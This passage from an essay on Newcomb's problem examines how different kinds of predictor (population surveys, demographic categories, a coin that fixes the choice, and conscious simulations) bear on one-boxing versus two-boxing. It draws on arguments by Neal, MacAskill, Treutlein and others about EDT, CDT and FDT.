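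So a predictor that reads a trait nobody can change can still respond to a change of policy, as long as it learned what the trait indicates from people who had already changed their policy.

### Asking how other people choose

Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem has a simpler predictor of this sort, which makes the same prediction for everyone. It persuades a sample of the population that the game is real and watches how they choose. If more than half of the population would take one box, it puts the million in every opaque box. Otherwise it leaves them all empty. Players learn how large the majority is, say 80%, but not which choice the majority favours.

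A woman who considers herself typical, and who begins by thinking that either majority is equally likely, can treat her own choice as evidence of what most people do. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do so is

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The prediction is therefore 80% reliable for her, whichever choice she makes. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, so it recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because her choice doesn't affect the survey.

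Neal would take both boxes. One-boxers can't cite their wealth as a reason to one-box here, since either everyone finds the million or nobody does, and two-boxers in the same population always leave with $1,000 more. One-boxers expect to be rich because they take their own choice as a sign that most people one-box.

The two kinds of policy change give different results in a town of 10,000 people who all take both boxes. The predictor surveys them and leaves every opaque box empty, so each person gets $1,000. If everyone had switched to one-boxing before the survey, the predictor would have filled every box and each person would have received $1,000,000. If only one woman had switched, the majority would still have been two-boxers, so her opaque box would have been empty and she would have received nothing.

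The own-policy effect is −$1,000 and the others' effect is +$1,000,000, as in the prisoner's dilemma between strangers. The universal test favors one-boxing by a wide margin, even though the own-policy effect favors two-boxing.

As with a vote, one person's switch matters only if the predictor counts her choice and it changes the result. She gains on average by switching only if the chance of this is more than one in a thousand. In a town where nearly everyone two-boxes, that chance is practically zero.

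The universal result also depends on the predictor taking a new survey. If it relies on a survey from before the change, everyone takes one box and finds it empty. In one sense, the predictor's method is the same in both cases, since "fill the boxes if most people one-box" and "leave the boxes empty in this town" both describe what it does now. But the two descriptions give opposite results when people change.

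### Sorting people into categories

A predictor can combine traits with statistics, and Neal thinks someone with enough money and few scruples could build one today. The builder would sort people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and find out how often people in each category take one box. To get accurate figures, the builder would have to convince people in a trial group that they were playing for real, perhaps by bribing others to vouch for the predictor's record.

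Simply predicting the commoner choice in each category usually makes the predictor better at spotting one group than the other. To be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, it sometimes has to predict at random. Let w be a category's share of the population, q the share of its members who one-box, and p the probability that the predictor fills a member's box. Summing over categories,

accuracy among one-boxers = sum of (p × q × w) ÷ sum of (q × w)

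accuracy among two-boxers = sum of ((1 − p) × (1 − q) × w) ÷ sum of ((1 − q) × w)

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and 20% belong to one in which 55% do. In a population of 10,000, the large category contains 400 one-boxers and 7,600 two-boxers, and the small one contains 1,100 one-boxers and 900 two-boxers. If the predictor fills boxes only for people in the small category, it correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it also fills boxes for about 14% of people in the large category, chosen at random, it correctly predicts about 77% of each.

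It then fills about 3,110 boxes altogether. Three different numbers could be full if everyone became a one-boxer:

- about 3,110, if the predictor keeps the probabilities it uses now
- 7,700, if it collects new figures but deliberately makes enough mistakes to stay at 77%
- 10,000, if it collects new figures and tries to be right as often as possible

The second formula is no help in choosing between them. Once there are no two-boxers, accuracy among two-boxers means zero divided by zero.

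A woman who switched alone would still belong to the same category, and she would not be in the trial group that the predictor's figures came from. Her box would be as likely to be full as before, so she would lose $1,000.

Neal recommends taking both boxes against any predictor of this kind. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and favourite books, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time. A player doesn't know whether it uses church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if she knew exactly how such facts were connected with her choice and with the prediction, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as she should smoke in the lesion case. Since this would be true whatever the connections were, she should take both boxes without knowing them. He suspects that people one-box because there are too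 many possible connections to picture, whereas in the lesion case they only have to picture the lesion as present or absent.

Many people do one-box against a predictor like this. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky falsely told 40 people that a computer program had analysed their answers to several dozen earlier questions and predicted their next choice. They said that 92% of earlier participants who took one box had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of those who took both. Sixty-five per cent of the 40 took one box. The experimenters later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the experimenters chose it to fit the same 40 people. The stakes were only about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of what people would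 do for a million.

### Philosophers, Scots and the English

A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), which Neal quotes, sets category prediction in a game show. An oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and is right 99% of the time. A working parent of three takes one box and wins the million. Cassandra asks the next contestant only about being a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes while her classmates nod, and finds the opaque one empty. She leaves muttering that it was a good thing she took both, because otherwise she would have gotten nothing.

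The three writers favour one-boxing, and Neal reads the scene as mockery of philosophers who don't, but he thinks the mockery fails. The student knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes and that Cassandra knew nothing else about her. So she can work out before choosing that the box is empty, and she would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. Neal tries to repair the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just begun her studies and has never heard her classmates' opinions. Her choice is then evidence about the box again if she considers herself a typical student, but not if she thinks her past makes her unusual, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and know nothing about former intelligence officers.

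The policy tests give clear answers about the student if we know how Cassandra learns. If all philosophy students had been one-boxers and Cassandra had learned this, she would have filled the student's box. If the student alone had been a one-boxer, Cassandra would have asked the same question, received the same answer and left the box empty.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses a predictor of this sort to argue against functional decision theory (FDT). Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor bases its prediction on the player's nationality. It doesn't run the player's decision function or anything like it, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks the same is true of the vast majority of ways to predict someone's choice, since a Newcomb problem only requires a predictor slightly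 better than chance. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which its supporters used to argue for it.

Two of his other examples show why it matters what the predictor looks at. In one, it knows how the player has acted before. If she has long had a policy of one-boxing, her past acts may well reflect it, and the own-policy effect can then be large and positive. In the other, the predictor paints the transparent box green, her favourite colour, to make it harder for her to leave behind, so it influences her choice as well as forecasting it. Unless it checks how well she resists green boxes, a policy of one-boxing does not make the opaque box more likely to be filled.

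Abram Demski suggested that supporters of FDT could accept two-boxing when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. MacAskill replied that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. Neal thinks FDT faces much the same choice. If its followers take both boxes against a predictor that uses categories, they end up as poor as followers of CDT. If they take one, they have to suppose that the earlier players whose choices the predictor learned from would have chosen differently too, which he calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

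A defender of FDT replied to MacAskill that a player should ask whether the predictor is using something she can control by deciding. She can't control her nationality that way, so she should take both boxes if the predictor relies on it. This reply agrees with the own-policy effect, and accepting it means giving up the idea that one-boxing is right against every predictor with a good record.

MacAskill also thinks that FDT draws an arbitrary line. Suppose some physical state makes people one-box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent sees that the state will make the person one-box, and so puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend one-boxing here, and asks why sending the same influence through an agent should matter. One could make the agent cruder by small steps until it was only a mechanism, and at some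 point FDT's recommendation would have to change.

The defender replied that FDT recommends two-boxing whether or not an agent is involved, because the physical state still comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it. They added that a tiny change can reasonably reverse a choice, as when a traveller switches hotels over a small rise in price.

A mixed predictor makes the comparison with prices more exact. Suppose it picks a fraction s of the players at random and models them perfectly, and goes by nationality for the rest. A woman who had been a one-boxer all along would gain on average

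s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This amount rises smoothly with s. The better policy changes when s passes 0.001, but the two policies are worth the same at that point, so being just above or just below it makes no important difference. The formula doesn't answer MacAskill's harder question of when a crude mechanism counts as a model of someone. We can work out the own-policy effect without answering that question if we know whether the mechanism would have filled her box had her policy been different.

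### Deciding the choice by a coin

Treutlein built a case in which the predictor determines your choice instead of modeling or reading anything. On the day you came into existence, a being with flawless powers of prediction tossed a coin. If it landed heads, the being put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made you a person who would take one box in this problem. If it landed tails, the being left the box empty and made you a two-boxer. You don't know how it ensured your choice. It may have given you a decision theory, or added a single rule to an ordinary brain.

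Treutlein thinks you should take one box, as EDT recommends. Everyone who does so gets the million, and if you took one box, you would learn that the coin had landed heads. CDT and timeless decision theory recommend taking both, because your decision can't affect a coin toss or be a copy of it.

In a second version, the being tosses the coin and creates you as before, then simulates your decision and fills the box according to the result. Treutlein expects UDT to recommend one-boxing here and finds this curious, because in both versions every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,000.

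The universal test separates the two versions. Suppose the being has made 10,000 people, half of them after tails, and they all take one box despite how it made them. In the first version, 5,000 boxes are full, because the coin alone determines where the money goes. In the second, all 10,000 are full, because the simulations all show one-boxing. So the test can give different answers about two problems whose actual results are identical in every case. It depends on what would fill the boxes if behaviour changed, which can't be read from records of past games.

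Supposing that everyone one-boxes is awkward, because the being ensured that people created after tails would take both boxes. If its method can't fail, everyone one-boxes only if the coin lands heads 10,000 times in a row, and then every box is full in both versions.

One reader of Treutlein's post objected that EDT deserves no credit for the winners' success. The reader imagined three teachers, of CDT, EDT and a theory like FDT, each raising one child made after heads and one made after tails. In every pair, the heads child gets the million and the tails child gets $1,000, whatever the teacher taught. Treutlein answered that if teaching could change how the children decide, the link between coin and choice would disappear, and if it couldn't, the being might have ensured that a child made after tails would find the arguments for EDT unconvincing.

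That answer explains how the link could survive the teaching, but the teaching still wouldn't affect who gets the money. An experiment like Greene's, which assigns decision theories at random, would find that half of each group got the million.

Readers who favoured updateless or functional theories disagreed about the verdict. One, who had worked on UDT for years, thought a selfish UDT agent would take one box, because she can prove from the description that one-boxing implies a full box. A supporter of FDT would take both boxes, but called the decision "completely redundant", because the coin has settled it either way. Another reader was wary of the case because the being could never put a person who always one-boxes into the tails version. Treutlein concedes that the case hardly looks like a decision problem from outside, because an onlooker would just see the being forcing people to choose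 one way or the other.

### Simulating the person

Neal doubts that categories could ever make a predictor almost perfect, say 99.99% accurate. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes back to them as they think, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that the predictor would have to measure a person's brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and surroundings to foresee such things. Treutlein's being achieves perfect accuracy without a simulation, but only by controlling what people choose, whereas the predictors Neal considers don't interfere with their participants' thinking.

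If a detailed simulation of a person is conscious, as Neal assumes, a woman deciding what to do can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half, and wants the real participant to be rich whichever she is. If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is simulated, it causes the predictor to fill the real box, a gain of $1,000,000. By the standards of CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is

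0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends one-boxing too. Neal concludes that people are right to find one-boxing obvious when the predictor is almost perfect, but that this doesn't support EDT. He thinks they should take both boxes when the predictor is less accurate and uses categories.

Neal's argument depends on whether the simulation is conscious, as well as on how the predictor responds to the participant's policy. If the simulation were not conscious, she would know that she was the real participant, and Neal would then treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes. But universal one-boxing would fill just as many boxes if the simulation were unconscious, and a woman who had always been a one-boxer would gain just as much. Both policy tests therefore favour one-boxing whether or not the simulation is conscious, while Neal's advice changes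 even though consciousness has no effect on the money.

He also shows that always taking one box need not be the best policy against simulations. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and that the real participant and each simulated one randomise independently. The best policy is then to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. Two of the three simulations are very unlikely to do so, and the real participant occasionally picks up an extra $1,000. The average gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, and it is possible because the real and simulated participants can act differently while following the same policy.

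The usual predictor accuracy of 99% falls between the cases Neal is sure about. He accepts that an imperfect model might be too good to count as using categories but not good enough to be conscious, and he doesn't know whether FDT would have an advantage over CDT in that case.

### What the story has to specify

The test gives a definite answer about a predictor once the description of the problem settles these facts:

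- **What the predictor looks at.** It may be a model of the person's reasoning, a trait of hers, her past behaviour or other people's choices.
- **Whether a different policy would have altered it.** A person's policy can't change the genes she was conceived with, but it can show in her past behaviour or in a model of how she thinks.
- **When the predictor got its figures, and whether it would get new ones.** A change that comes after the survey but before the prediction has no effect on a predictor that never repeats the survey.
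- **What the predictor would do with new figures.** It may try to be right as often as possible or keep to a set accuracy.
- **How people come to follow the new policy.** If a gene influences the choice, something has to lead the carriers to one-box without changing the gene or the way the predictor reads it.

Working out the own-policy effect also requires knowing whether the person's own choices are among the figures and how likely those choices are to change the result. Yudkowsky and Soares provide most of this information by describing a predictor that builds an accurate model of the agent. All of it is missing from a version of Newcomb's problem that states only that the predictor has been right 99% of the time.
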